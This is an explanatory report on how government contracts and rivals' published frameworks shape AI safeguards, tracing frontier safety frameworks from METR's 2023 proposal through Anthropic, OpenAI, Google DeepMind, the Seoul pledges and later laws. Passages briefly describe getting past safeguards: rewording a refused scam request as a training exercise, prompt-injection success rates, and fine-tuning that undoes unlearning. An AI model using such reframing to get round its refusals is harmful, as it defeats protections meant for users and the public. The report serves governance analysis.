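# How government purchasing and rivals' examples set standards for AI safeguards

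## What are AI safeguards, and what does a government decide when it buys a model?

An AI safeguard is any measure that a developer takes to prevent harm from an AI model. Developers include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, whose best-known models, ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, answer questions, write computer code and carry out longer tasks for users. The harms that safeguards are meant to prevent range from help with a scam to help with a biological weapon. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), written with advice from a panel representing more than 30 countries and international organisations, found that most safeguards are still voluntary, though a few jurisdictions have begun to require some of them by law.

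Developers face pressure even over voluntary safeguards, because rivals, lawmakers and customers compare one developer's published safeguards with another's. Governments are also large customers, and they can write what they want into the contract. A government that buys a model makes a decision about safeguards even if nobody at the agency thinks about them, because it either accepts the limits in the vendor's standard terms or changes them by striking out a term.

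### In the model, around it, in the contract

Some safeguards are built into the model itself. For example, a well-trained model refuses to write a fake bank text message asking for a password. In one common training method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate the model's answers and the developer adjusts the model towards the ones they rated highly. Developers can also remove dangerous material, such as some virology papers, from the training text. Both methods put the safeguard in the model's weights, the numbers that determine what it produces.

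Suppose the same person rewords the request as an exercise for a staff course on fraud, and the model writes the message. Software around the model can still catch it. A filter checks requests before they reach the model and answers before they reach the user. Monitoring picks up patterns across many requests, such as an account requesting two hundred bank messages in one night, and access checks determine who gets an account. AI companies frequently disable accounts they find being used for crime, according to Bengio and colleagues, and they also vet users so that only people they trust can use certain models.

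The contractual safeguard is the usage policy, the developer's published rules on what customers may and may not do with its models. If a landlord pastes in forty applications for a flat and asks for a ranking, a trained refusal or a filter is unlikely to stop the request, because nothing in it looks like a crime. But if the usage policy forbids customers to leave housing decisions to the model, the landlord has broken an agreement, and the developer can close the account. Much of what a government might want from a model is similarly hard to judge from the request alone. Summarising a thousand messages is the same task for the model whether they are complaints about a bus service or the correspondence of people under surveillance. A developer that wants to limit surveillance without limiting ordinary uses will probably have to do it in the contract.

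Where a safeguard sits also determines how easily anyone can lift it for one customer. A developer can waive a usage policy with a signature or loosen a filter for a single account. A trained refusal is harder to remove, since the developer may have to supply a different version of the model. Open-weight models, whose weights anyone may download, come without the developer's own filters and monitoring, and even the safeguards inside their weights are weak. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) described research in which extra training on fewer than 100 examples undid techniques meant to make a model forget dangerous knowledge.

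No single layer of safeguards is reliable. According to developers' own figures for major models released between April 2024 and July 2025, attackers who had ten tries at a "prompt injection" (an input designed to get round a model's safeguards) succeeded about half the time. The rate had been falling, and those models are now old, but the figures show why developers combine several layers, which engineers call defence in depth. These layers also have drawbacks. Filters take extra computing power, account bans can hit safety researchers, and removing the coding skills that help attackers makes a model less useful to ordinary programmers. A customer who asks for fewer safeguards may therefore just want a product that works.

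### Frameworks and capability thresholds

A frontier safety framework is a published document in which a developer lists the dangerous capabilities it tests for and commits to certain steps if it finds them. It covers the developer's own conduct, whereas a usage policy binds the customer. In November 2025, Bengio and colleagues counted at least 12 companies that had published or announced a framework: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI, Nvidia, Cohere, Magic, Naver and G42. More than half of the frameworks dated from that year.

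The central part of a framework is the capability threshold, a stated level of dangerous capability at which the framework calls for stronger safeguards. For example, a developer may commit to tighten security, control deployment more closely and monitor use in real time if tests show that a model could meaningfully help a novice make and use a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. OpenAI's 2025 framework had two such levels. "High" meant that a model could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and it called for safeguards and security controls. "Critical" meant that a model could open up unprecedented routes to severe harm, and it called for a halt to further development until the safeguards met a stricter standard.

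In practice, developers have acted before they could tell whether a model had crossed a threshold. In 2025 Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each put stronger protections on new models because their tests could not rule out that the models would help someone create a biological weapon. The frameworks typically lack the explicit numerical limits on risk that aviation and nuclear regulators use. Bengio and colleagues found little outside assessment of whether companies follow their frameworks, partly because no standard audit exists. Companies can also rewrite the frameworks, as several did in 2025. A government that relies on a vendor's framework is therefore relying mostly on the vendor's interpretation of its own tests.

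### Law, standards bodies and habit

People use the word "standard" for things that differ widely in how binding they are. Some standards are laws, which the developers they cover must follow. The European Union's AI Act, in force since 2024, sets transparency, copyright and safety requirements for general-purpose models. California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) requires developers to disclose their safety frameworks and report incidents.

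Other standards come from organizations whose job is to write them. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes an AI Risk Management Framework, which companies follow because they find it useful or because someone with power over them insists.

Some standards also arise because developers all do the same thing. The usual example is the system card, a document in which a developer publishes the results of its pre-release tests and basic facts about the model. Bengio and colleagues describe publishing one as common practice. People then expect a developer that publishes nothing to explain why, even where no law applies.

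A voluntary standard can become a legal requirement. AI developers began publishing safety frameworks by choice in 2023. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 of them promised to do so, and California then attached legal duties to the frameworks. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary, but it gives signatories a way to comply with the AI Act. More than two dozen companies had signed it by December 2025.

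A purchasing rule can also make a voluntary text compulsory, but only for those who want to sell to the government. Legal 500's *GSA's New AI Contracting Clause* (2026) describes a small example, a US contract clause of September 2026 that borrows a list of activities from an appendix to NIST's framework. A subcontractor that handles government data while doing anything on the list must accept some of the clause's terms.

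### The steps of a purchase

Procurement is how a government chooses, contracts for and pays for goods and services. US federal procurement follows a fixed order, which the Congressional Research Service's *Overview of the Federal Procurement Process and Resources* (2023) describes.

1. **Requirement.** An agency determines what it needs and how best to buy it.
2. **Solicitation.** For a new contract above $25,000 (the figure in 2023), the agency posts a public document that describes the purchase, gives companies instructions for their offers, names the method of selection and sets a deadline.
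3. **Evaluation.** Officials judge the offers by the criteria in the solicitation.
4. **Award.** The agency signs with a company, usually just one, after checking that the company is "responsible".
5. **Contract administration.** Officials monitor performance, pay invoices and agree changes to the contract.
6. **Renewal.** Where the contract has an option period, the agency decides whether to take it up.

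The Federal Acquisition Regulation governs these steps, and it is being overhauled. According to Schwabe's *The Revolutionary FAR Overhaul Enters Phase Two*, its council first replaced each part on an interim basis through model class deviations and is now turning those into permanent rules. A class deviation is an authorised departure from the acquisition regulations for a whole class of contracts. Agencies can use one before formal rulemaking, so the government's purchasing terms can change in weeks.

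An agency can add safeguards at several of these points. It can put one into the requirement (for example, that the model must keep a record of the steps it took), give it weight in the evaluation, or write it into the contract. To check that a company is responsible, officials look at its finances, past performance, facilities, and record of integrity and business ethics, according to the list that GSA, the government's central purchasing agency, gives for its own contracts. These criteria cover only the seller, so if the government cares how the model behaves, it has to put that in writing somewhere else.

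Renewal deserves more attention for AI than for most software because a developer may replace its model several times during one contract, and each new version may be trained to refuse different requests. An agency's evaluation of the old version therefore doesn't cover the new one. The agency can ask for a contract term requiring notice of model changes, or it can wait and evaluate the model again when deciding whether to extend the contract.

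### GSA, its Schedule and the vendor's own terms

Most agencies do not go through the whole sequence to get a chatbot. The General Services Administration (GSA) does much of the work for them. GSA said in August 2025 that it oversaw more than $110 billion in products and services through federal contracts. Its main tool for commercial products is the Multiple Award Schedule, also known as the Federal Supply Schedule. GSA's *Multiple Award Schedule* defines it as a long-term governmentwide contract with commercial companies.

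The Schedule works like a catalogue. GSA solicits and evaluates offers and awards contracts to many vendors, and agencies then order what they need at the listed prices. In 2023 vendors paid GSA 0.75% of each sale to cover the running costs. A Schedule contract lasts five years and has three five-year extension options, so it can run for up to twenty years.

GSA added Claude, Gemini and ChatGPT to the Schedule on 5 August 2025. This appealed to agencies because they could buy quickly on terms already in place. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI, Google and Anthropic Get Approval for Civilian Contracts* (2025) noted that they would ordinarily have spent months negotiating their own. The arrangement also gives GSA a good deal of influence, because one decision about the Schedule's terms can affect orders from dozens of agencies.

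Vendors have mostly set those terms for ordinary software. Under the Federal Acquisition Regulation's *12.212 Computer software*, in its text of March 2026, agencies buy commercial software under "licenses customarily provided to the public", and the government gets only the rights that the licence specifies. Officials generally should not require a vendor to give up wider rights unless both sides agree. The Defense Department's counterpart, *227.7202-1 Policy*, has nearly the same wording. The law firm Wiley Rein wrote in *GSA Delays Rollout of AI Procurement Terms and Conditions* (2026) that, for purchases on the Schedule, GSA typically accepts the vendor's licence or terms of use and adds a standard clause to deal with any terms that conflict with federal law.

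For an AI model, this means the usage policy can become part of the government's contract along with the rest of the vendor's terms. But the regulation requires that the licence both be consistent with federal law and satisfy the government's needs.

That second half leaves room for dispute. A developer can argue that an agency buying a commercial product should accept the same limits as every other customer. The agency can answer that a licence blocking a lawful part of its work does not satisfy its needs, and that legislatures and courts, not suppliers, should decide what the state may do. Both arguments have some merit. The regulation does not settle which is right for a given use, and mostly leaves the parties to bargain or the agency to buy elsewhere.

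### A floor for the vendor, or a ban on the vendor's limits

When the government writes its own terms, it can require minimum safeguards from the vendor. GSA's clause on large language models (the kind of model behind chatbots), which took effect on 19 October 2026, mostly does this. According to MeriTalk's *GSA’s New AI Contract Safeguards Take Effect*, vendors must protect government data, report security incidents within 72 hours, and give officials reasonable means to oversee the model and intervene.

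The government can also forbid the vendor to restrict how it uses a model. An any-lawful-use term lets the government use the model for every legal purpose, whatever the developer's usage policy says. The Pentagon and Anthropic fell out over a demand for such a term. GSA's March 2026 draft contained a licence for "any lawful Government purpose", according to Mondaq's *GSA's New AI Clause*. The draft also barred the model from refusing work because of the vendor's discretionary policies. GSA pulled back from the licence in June.

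One contract can contain both kinds of term without contradiction. An agency may want a vendor to guard its data closely and also want no vendor rule to stop a lawful task. However, the terms can differ greatly in how much they require of the vendor. A vendor can waive a usage policy with a signature, but a promise that the model will not refuse affects how the model is trained.

The company that signs the contract may not control the model's training. Mondaq's example is a 200-person firm that sells a document-analysis tool to the Department of Veterans Affairs through the Schedule. The firm gets the underlying model from a developer under click-through terms it cannot negotiate. To bind that developer, the government has to use a flow-down, which requires the main contractor to put the same terms into its contracts with its own suppliers. The small firm then has to persuade the much larger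 developer to accept those terms.

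## How does one developer's published safeguard become a reference point for others?

Contract terms bind only the companies that sign them. A developer's published safeguard can spread further, because anyone can read it and ask why another developer has nothing similar. The best-documented case is the frontier safety framework, which went from a non-profit's proposal to a legal duty in California in almost exactly two years.

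### The first policy, September 2023

The non-profit was METR, then called ARC Evals, which tests AI models for dangerous capabilities. Its *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023) set out the idea of a policy in which a developer specifies what level of capability it can handle safely with its current protections, and when it would stop deploying or building more capable models until those protections improve. METR wanted each policy to cover five things: the test results that would indicate it is unsafe to continue, the protections needed, the testing procedure, the response if protections fall short (including a readiness to pause), and a way for outsiders to check that the developer follows the policy.

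Anthropic was the first developer to publish a Responsible Scaling Policy, on 19 September 2023, a week before the 26 September date on METR's page. Anthropic (2023) thanked ARC Evals for "originating and spearheading" the framework that inspired its approach.

Anthropic kept the central rule that tests for dangerous capabilities decide whether development may continue. METR had suggested that a developer might continue in some circumstances if reckless rivals posed a greater danger, and Anthropic likewise allowed itself to loosen its restrictions in such an "extreme emergency".

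Its main addition was a scale of AI Safety Levels (ASLs), loosely modelled on the US government's biosafety levels for laboratories. A chess program is ASL-1, and the chatbots of 2023 appeared to be ASL-2. A system reaches ASL-3 if it substantially raises the risk of catastrophic misuse compared with search engines or textbooks, or if it shows low-level autonomous capabilities. Anthropic promised not to deploy an ASL-3 model if expert testers attacked it and found any meaningful risk of catastrophic misuse. It left ASL-4 undefined but promised to write the measures for that level before reaching ASL-3.

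Anthropic wanted other leading labs to copy the policy, hoping this would create a "race to the top" in which companies compete to solve safety problems. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, made this case at the British government's AI Safety Summit that November. In *Dario Amodei's prepared remarks from the AI Safety Summit*, Amodei (2023) gave other companies practical advice on writing such a policy. He had spent 10–20% of his time on Anthropic's policy for three months, and he recommended turning the policy's protocols into product requirements, so that a team that missed a safety deadline could not ship on time. He also called these policies a prototype for regulation, though he did not want Anthropic's text copied literally into law.

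METR had a good explanation of why a conditional promise to stop might appeal widely. People who thought AI extremely dangerous could support it, and so could people who thought the worry premature, since they didn't expect the condition to be met soon. That expectation also made the promise easy to copy in 2023, because a company could adopt the whole structure without changing any product it was selling. Anthropic assured its customers that the policy would not disrupt the products they used.

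### OpenAI, December 2023

OpenAI published its *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* on 18 December 2023, three months after Anthropic published its own framework. In it, OpenAI credits other organisations for publishing Responsible Scaling Policies and encourages the rest of the industry to adopt similar approaches. However, the credit links to METR's page rather than Anthropic's.

OpenAI kept the idea of graded levels that determine whether a model may go forward. Both companies even used the same baseline for dangerous information, textbooks and search engines. That match could be the result of copying, but it is weak evidence because researchers were already debating biological risk in those terms.

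The largest change was that OpenAI scored four categories separately, whereas Anthropic assigned one level to a whole model. The categories were cybersecurity; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; persuasion; and model autonomy. OpenAI planned to score a model in each category from low to critical, both before and after safeguards. It would deploy a model only if every score after safeguards was medium or lower, and develop it further only if every score was high or lower.

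Under OpenAI's scheme, a model that could find and exploit serious flaws in well-defended computer systems without human help would score high for cybersecurity. OpenAI could continue to develop it, but could not release it until safeguards brought the score down to medium. Under Anthropic's scheme, the same discovery would have put the whole model's level in question.

OpenAI revised this arrangement in 2025. Its *Preparedness Framework* now ties safeguards directly to its "High" and "Critical" thresholds, which is closer to the design Google DeepMind had published the year before. *Updating our Preparedness Framework* thanks "industry peers" for their insights but does not name them, so the resemblance does not establish where the change came from.

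The same revision introduced Safeguards Reports, in which OpenAI would describe its protections and how it had verified them. In May 2025, Anthropic produced a report that it later called its Safeguards Report. Each company may therefore have borrowed from the other, although the name is obvious enough that they could have chosen it independently.

### Google DeepMind, May 2024

Google DeepMind's framework, published on 17 May 2024, acknowledged other work much more clearly. Dragan, King and Dafoe (2024) wrote in *Introducing the Frontier Safety Framework* that it followed "the emerging approach of Responsible Capability Scaling". The British government had promoted the idea under that name, and Anthropic welcomed the government's support in *Responsible Capability Scaling*. Google DeepMind cited the British guidance, METR's proposal, Anthropic's policy and OpenAI's framework in a footnote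 to its *Frontier Safety Framework*, and also thanked METR for its expertise. This is the best direct evidence that a developer designed its framework with its rivals' frameworks in mind.

Google DeepMind kept the sequence of threshold, test and response. It called its thresholds Critical Capability Levels and defined seven across autonomy, biosecurity, cybersecurity and machine-learning research. To set each one, it identified a way a model could cause harm and worked out the minimum capabilities the model would need. One cybersecurity level, for example, was the ability to help an amateur carry out a severe attack, such as one on critical national infrastructure.

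Google DeepMind also set a timetable for testing its models. It aimed to test them at every sixfold increase in "effective compute", which combines the size of a model and its training data with improvements in algorithms. It also aimed to test after every three months of fine-tuning, the further training that adapts a finished model. It wanted the tests to give warning early enough that a model would not cross a threshold between two rounds.

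Google DeepMind's planned response was less strict than METR's proposal. If a model reached the alarm point before its protections were ready, the company would either pause deployment or development, or "implement additional protocols", such as more precise tests.

Outside commentators immediately compared Google DeepMind's new framework with its predecessors. *DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework is weak and unambitious* directs readers to Anthropic's policy, OpenAI's framework and METR's list of components for comparison. *On DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework* matched Google DeepMind's levels with Anthropic's and OpenAI's systems and pointed out that the framework covered only biology, while OpenAI's also covered chemical, radiological and nuclear threats. Google DeepMind had already listed those as candidates for a later version. By September 2025, Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety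 Framework* (2025) covered all four, along with "harmful manipulation", which is similar to the persuasion category in OpenAI's first framework.

### The Seoul commitments

Google DeepMind published its framework a few days before an AI summit in Seoul, where it planned to discuss the framework with other industry leaders, according to Semafor's *Google DeepMind launches new framework to assess the dangers of AI models*. At the summit, sixteen companies agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, promising to produce frameworks and evaluate their models for severe risks. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* notes that three of them, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, already had detailed policies. The pledge mostly confirmed what those three were doing and created a new task for the other thirteen.

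The commitments adopted the general structure of tests, thresholds and protections but expressed it as high-level objectives, so each company had to fill in the details. This made the commitments acceptable to firms with very different products, but it also meant that two companies could both meet them even if one's document was much stricter than the other's.

The signatories had until the next summit, held in Paris in February 2025, to publish their frameworks. The deadline seems to have mattered. On 7 February, OpenAI (2025) published a progress report on its voluntary commitments. By March, METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) listed twelve published policies. Since most of the frameworks that Bengio and colleagues counted dated from 2025, at least seven probably appeared in the first three months of that year. Companies that were only copying one another would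 more likely have published at irregular intervals.

METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, in an edition from around the end of 2025, listed six signatories of the pledge that had yet to publish a framework: 01.AI, Inflection AI, Minimax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI. IBM had only summarised its existing governance practices, and Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on its devices. The pledge did not force anyone to publish, and some of these organisations were not building the most capable models, so a framework may have seemed less urgent to them.

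### From pledge to law

Three sets of rules followed, starting with the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI in July 2025. California's governor signed SB 53 that September, and New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December. The RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. All three call on developers of the most capable models to write down how they assess and manage catastrophic risks.

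Lawmakers adopted the procedure more than the content. SB 53 lets developers choose their own safety levels or thresholds rather than imposing Anthropic's levels or Google DeepMind's list. But it makes publication compulsory, so a company can no longer drop its framework just because publishing one has become inconvenient. It also adds reporting duties. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, mention quarterly reports on catastrophic risk under SB 53 and "Safety and Security Reports" under the EU code.

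Anthropic (2026) listed the EU code as an example of governments starting to "require" frameworks, but it used the word loosely, because the code remains voluntary.

The companies' documents very likely influenced these laws, though the evidence does not show which company's text mattered most. Anthropic claimed that the principles behind such voluntary standards, including its own, had helped to inform the laws. Williams and Freund, researchers at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), went further and described the frameworks as a foundation for regulation in all three places. Neither account quotes a legislator or a drafting record. However, the laws' requirements are similar to those in the companies' documents, and some politicians were discussing responsible scaling two years before California's SB 53. In 2023 METR pointed to a California state senator's press release and a speech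 by Michelle Donelan, then the British technology secretary, that both discussed the idea.

The laws have in turn affected the frameworks. Anthropic wrote a separate Frontier Compliance Framework to meet its legal obligations and kept the Responsible Scaling Policy for its voluntary plans. In April 2026, Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) added Anthropic's SB 53 compliance document to the sources it cites. Other companies can now follow Anthropic's voluntary policy or copy only the document that satisfies the law.

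### Which channels did the work?

Anthropic mostly credits imitation for the spread of frameworks like its own. In February 2026 it wrote that OpenAI and Google DeepMind had adopted broadly similar frameworks "within a few months" of its announcement. That is accurate for OpenAI, but Google DeepMind took eight months, and by then it could also draw on OpenAI's framework, METR's proposal and the British guidance.

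Anthropic also has an interest in the claim, since it had justified the policy partly by the effect it would have on others. Williams and Freund, who are more independent, also think that many companies modelled their frameworks on Anthropic's. The acknowledgements suggest a more mixed history, in which METR advised or inspired all three early publishers and the British government promoted the idea under its own name. Anthropic's example probably made it easier for rivals to act by showing that a company could publish such a policy and keep selling its products. It is much harder to say whether OpenAI would have written a framework without it.

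Joint pledges are the most plausible explanation for why frameworks spread beyond the first three companies, because many appeared around the Paris deadline. Earlier joint pledges also preceded the first frameworks. In July 2023 several companies made voluntary commitments at the White House, and both Anthropic and OpenAI referred to them in their first framework documents. Anthropic described its ASL-2 measures as overlapping significantly with those commitments. The frameworks turned some of the general promises into levels and tests.

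METR hoped that outsiders would compare and criticise developers' policies, and that the policies would improve as a result. Outsiders did both. METR compiled the elements that the early frameworks had in common, which gave later companies something close to a template. In its 2025 revision, Google DeepMind replaced its citation of METR's original proposal with a later METR page and added technical reports from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. But it is difficult to find a specific clause that a developer changed in response to criticism. OpenAI thanked external researchers for contributing to its 2025 revision but did not say what they had changed.

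Companies have also written rivals' safeguards into the rules they use to judge their own models. When Google DeepMind decides whether the remaining risk of a release is acceptable, it considers, among other factors, the capabilities and protections of other public models. It reasons that its own release probably adds little risk if similar models are available with few protections. It may also treat its security as adequate if that security matches or exceeds what others apply to comparable models. The comparison can therefore lead a company to strengthen or relax its safeguards, depending on how careful its rivals are.

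Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) includes an appendix of commitments related to competitors. Anthropic promises that if it has strong evidence that a competitor has more effective protections, it will make a significant effort to match them, provided the cost is comparable. Williams and Freund welcomed this promise and urged other companies to make a similar one. They also worried that rivals would copy Anthropic's decision, in the same revision, to drop its pledge to pause.

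A policy that keeps changing is awkward to measure others against. METR's *Published company policies* lists nine versions of Anthropic's policy, starting in September 2023 and ending with version 3.4, which Anthropic dates to July 2026. Five of the nine came out in 2026. A company that matched the first version may therefore not match the current one, even if it has changed nothing itself.

There is less evidence for two other possible channels, customer questionnaires and staff movement. Large customers often send suppliers questionnaires about security, and they could ask whether an AI developer has a safety framework, but no public evidence shows that such a questionnaire led a developer to adopt one. Among staff, Holden Karnofsky clearly connects two of the documents. He helped METR with the framing and language of its 2023 proposal and later led the development of version 3.0 of Anthropic's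 policy. This is an example of expertise moving from an adviser's circle into a lab, not of an employee carrying a safeguard from one lab to another. The latter may well happen, but it rarely leaves a public record.

### Restricted release of cyber-capable models

Companies openly acknowledged borrowing the frameworks, but influence is harder to trace when companies merely behave alike. In 2026, three developers limited access to models with strong cyber capabilities, such as finding software flaws and writing code to exploit them.

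In the spring, Anthropic offered Claude Mythos Preview to selected organisations through Project Glasswing, which it later extended to about 150 more in over fifteen countries. OpenAI vetted users who wanted its models for advanced security work and limited the cyber functions of GPT-6 Astra, which it released in September. Google released Gemini 4 Argon the same month, at first with restricted access.

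The order in which the companies restricted their models is consistent with imitation, but it would be the same if each company acted as soon as its own model became dangerous and Anthropic's reached that point first. The companies' earlier frameworks help distinguish these explanations because they show what each company had planned before it could see its rivals' decisions.

OpenAI had tracked cybersecurity risk since the first version of its safety framework in December 2023. Even then, it would not release a model whose cyber risk remained high after safeguards. Google DeepMind set two cyber thresholds in May 2024. By September 2025 it also considered the scope of a deployment when it judged risk, reasoning that a small, private release may be much less dangerous than a public one. Both companies had written down reasons for holding back a model of this kind well before Mythos Preview.

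Anthropic's early policy placed cyber operations under "active assessment" but never made them a formal risk category. Williams and Freund noticed that the February 2026 revision removed all references to them. Anthropic's decision to restrict Mythos Preview therefore seems to have come from a judgement about that particular model rather than from a policy threshold that its rivals could have copied.

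Separate responses to the same danger explain the decisions to restrict access better than imitation does, but imitation could still have affected how the companies restricted it. Once one developer has shown that it can choose partners, check them and give them early access, another can adopt the arrangement without inventing it. Rivals' restrictions can also influence Google DeepMind's decisions through its method of assessing risk. If rivals restrict their models, Google DeepMind can no longer argue that an unrestricted release would add little to what is already available.

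Internal records would be the most useful evidence. If they showed that OpenAI or Google settled on restricted access before learning of Anthropic's plans, imitation could not explain that decision. The details of the schemes would help too. The danger gives every company a reason to vet users, but not to use the same application questions or categories of approved organisation. Matching details would suggest copying, unless a government had asked all three companies for them.

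Developers' later behaviour could also indicate their motives. A developer that restricted a model with weak cyber skills would probably be copying others or avoiding criticism. If one company opened up access and the others quickly did the same without improving their safeguards, that would suggest they had been paying more attention to each other than to the danger.

### Documents about how a model should behave

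Developers also publish descriptions of how their models should behave. These are easier to reuse than a framework because they contain little about the company's internal organisation. OpenAI has released its Model Spec, and Anthropic has released Claude's constitution, under CC0, a Creative Commons tool that waives copyright as far as the law allows. A rival may copy either document, edit it and train a model on the result without asking permission or giving credit.

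There is no clear public record of a major rival reusing the newer documents. In the best-known earlier case, Anthropic acknowledged that its 2023 constitution included principles inspired by DeepMind's rules for Sparrow, a research chatbot. CC0 does not require companies to acknowledge reuse, so a lack of acknowledgements is weak evidence that nobody has reused the newer documents.

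## How similar are developers' safeguards now?

Researchers cannot always tell who copied whom, but they can measure how similar developers' safeguards are. Developers' documents are very similar in structure, but less similar in what they oblige the company to do. Two companies can use the same headings but set different thresholds, or set the same threshold but respond differently when a model crosses it. They can also make the same written commitments and then behave differently. There is less evidence about conduct, and much of it comes from the companies themselves.

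### The same headings

In the December 2025 edition of *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, METR compared the twelve published frameworks by checking each for nine elements.

| Element | Frameworks with it | Companies without it |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards on deployment | 12 | none |
| Accountability, such as oversight by a board | 12 | none |
| A plan for updating the framework | 12 | none |
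| Security for model weights | 11 | Naver |
| Capability thresholds | 9 | Cohere, Naver, Nvidia |
| Conditions for halting deployment | 9 | Cohere, Magic, Nvidia |
| Timing and frequency of tests | 9 | Cohere, Nvidia, xAI |
| Conditions for halting development | 8 | Amazon, Cohere, Naver, xAI |
| Tests that draw out a model's full capabilities | 7 | Cohere, Magic, Naver, Nvidia, xAI |

Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and G42 have all nine elements. Amazon lacks only a condition for halting development. Cohere differs most from the others. Its framework has four of the nine elements and covers malware, child sexual exploitation, illegal discrimination and insecure code, while the other eleven frameworks all cover chemical or biological weapons in some form. Ten of the twelve frameworks cover cyberattacks, but only six cover the automation of AI research, and only Google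 DeepMind's and Nvidia's list manipulation.

Some of the resemblance is deliberate. In a footnote to its 2025 framework, OpenAI acknowledged that its Capability Reports and Safeguards Reports parallel Anthropic's policy. Anthropic had introduced both in October 2024, before OpenAI adopted Safeguards Reports. OpenAI also said that Meta's framework informed its criteria for deciding which risks to track.

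METR's count is limited because it treats a firm promise and a vague one the same. It is also dated, since Anthropic and Google DeepMind have each replaced the version of their safety policy that METR examined.

### Scoring the commitments

Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, tried to measure how much the same twelve documents commit each company to do. They worked at SaferAI, a non-profit specialising in AI risk management, and adapted their criteria from industries such as aviation, nuclear power and finance. They scored each company on 65 weighted criteria in four groups: identifying risks, analysing them, treating them, and governing the whole process. They gave a supporting quotation and a reason for each score.

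Anthropic came first with 34% and Cohere last with 8%. The median was 18%.

The researchers also calculated that a company would score 54%, three times the median, if it adopted the best practice any developer had already put in writing on each criterion. This is the most useful figure for judging similarity, because if all twelve companies had made the same commitments, that company would score no higher than any of them. Even Anthropic would gain 20 points by adopting what other companies already do better.

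The gap varies a good deal between the four groups.

| Group of criteria | Composite of best practices | Median company | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Governance | 75% | 20% | 55 |
| Treatment of risks | 54% | 21% | 33 |
| Identification of risks | 47% | 16% | 31 |
| Analysis and evaluation | 39% | 17% | 22 |

Companies differ most in governance. Anthropic scored 75% for having a dedicated executive responsible for risk, while G42, Cohere and Microsoft each scored 25% and the median was zero. Seven of the twelve companies scored zero on involving internal auditors.

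The companies are closer together in risk analysis, mainly because they are all weak at it. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept. Most also scored near zero on a related commitment, to look for dangers not already on their lists. The frameworks are therefore similar partly because they leave out the same things.

The scale compares a young field with industries that have decades of practice, so a score of 54% for the best that the whole industry has to offer may be less poor than it looks. Stelling and colleagues accept that low scores may be natural at this stage. The choice of scale is also open to argument. The criteria follow an earlier proposal by Campos, a co-author, and a company with a different idea of good risk management would lose marks where its approach differs from them. The scoring involves judgement, and it covers what a company has written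 down, which may be more or less than what it does.

The study is more persuasive on wording. Most of the companies use phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" when they describe serious steps like pausing development. This could matter in court, since SB 53 allows fines of up to $1 million when a developer violates its own framework. Stelling and colleagues note that it remains unclear what counts as a violation. It would presumably be hard to fine a company for failing to pause if it promised only to consider pausing.

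### One threshold in three documents

Help with chemical and biological weapons is the best category for comparing thresholds because nearly every framework covers it. The table gives the wording from the frameworks of Anthropic (July 2026), OpenAI (April 2025) and Google DeepMind (April 2026). OpenAI's wording may change soon, as the company said in August 2026 that it was rewriting its framework, but it was still applying the existing thresholds in September.

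| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whom the model helps | People with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree | "Novices", meaning anyone with a basic relevant technical background | Actors with low to medium resources |
| What it helps them do | Make or obtain chemical or biological weapons with catastrophic potential, and deploy them | Create known biological or chemical threats | Cause additional expected harm "at severe scale", including by radiological or nuclear means |
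| Baseline for comparison | None stated | Tools available in 2021 | A world without generative AI |
| What the company then requires | Protections at least as strong as its current ASL-3 measures | Security to its "High" standard, and misuse safeguards to the same standard before external release | Security level "2+" or security it otherwise judges adequate, plus safeguards and a safety case before external release |
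| Next level up | The model can stand in for rare specialists when a well-funded team develops a new weapon | The model can help an expert create a highly dangerous new threat, or can complete the whole process itself | None |
| What the next level requires | ASL-3-strength protections over a wider set of uses, and policy advice to governments | A halt to further development until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards | Not applicable |

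In the first row, Anthropic and OpenAI describe almost the same person. Their entries in the second row are less similar. If tests showed that a model could help a biology graduate produce a known pathogen but not spread it, the model would probably cross OpenAI's threshold. It might not cross Anthropic's, which also requires significant help with deployment.

Google DeepMind uses a different measure, expected harm, which depends on how likely an attack is and how bad it would be. The company therefore has to estimate how many people might attempt an attack as well as how much the model would help each of them. As a result, two companies could get identical test results and reach different conclusions about whether a model exceeds the risk threshold.

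None of the three thresholds quantifies how much help a model must give to reach it. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the 2025 revision, criticizes OpenAI's threshold because it could refer to enabling 0.01% of novices or 100% of them. The same criticism applies to the other two thresholds.

Each company's requirements at this first level aim to put strong protection in place before the public gets the model, but they differ in how much an outsider could check. Anthropic names particular safeguards, including filters at least as robust as its first Constitutional Classifiers, the system it uses to screen requests and answers. OpenAI requires its "High" standard, and an appendix gives examples of what would meet it. Google DeepMind mostly prescribes a process in which staff develop safeguards, test them and write a safety case, a structured argument with evidence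 that the remaining risk is acceptable. An internal body then decides whether it agrees.

Developers' security requirements differ in how they treat insiders. In May 2025, Anthropic excluded sophisticated insiders from the threats its ASL-3 security standard must withstand. It reasoned that this kind of weapons threat requires many people to have access to an unguarded model, which is more likely to happen through a jailbreak (a way round the safeguards) than through theft. Google DeepMind's level 2+ starts from the second level on a scale devised by the research organisation RAND and adds measures aimed partly at insiders, such as background checks and dedicated insider-risk teams. Both positions are defensible, but the difference would matter to a customer worried about a dishonest employee at the vendor.

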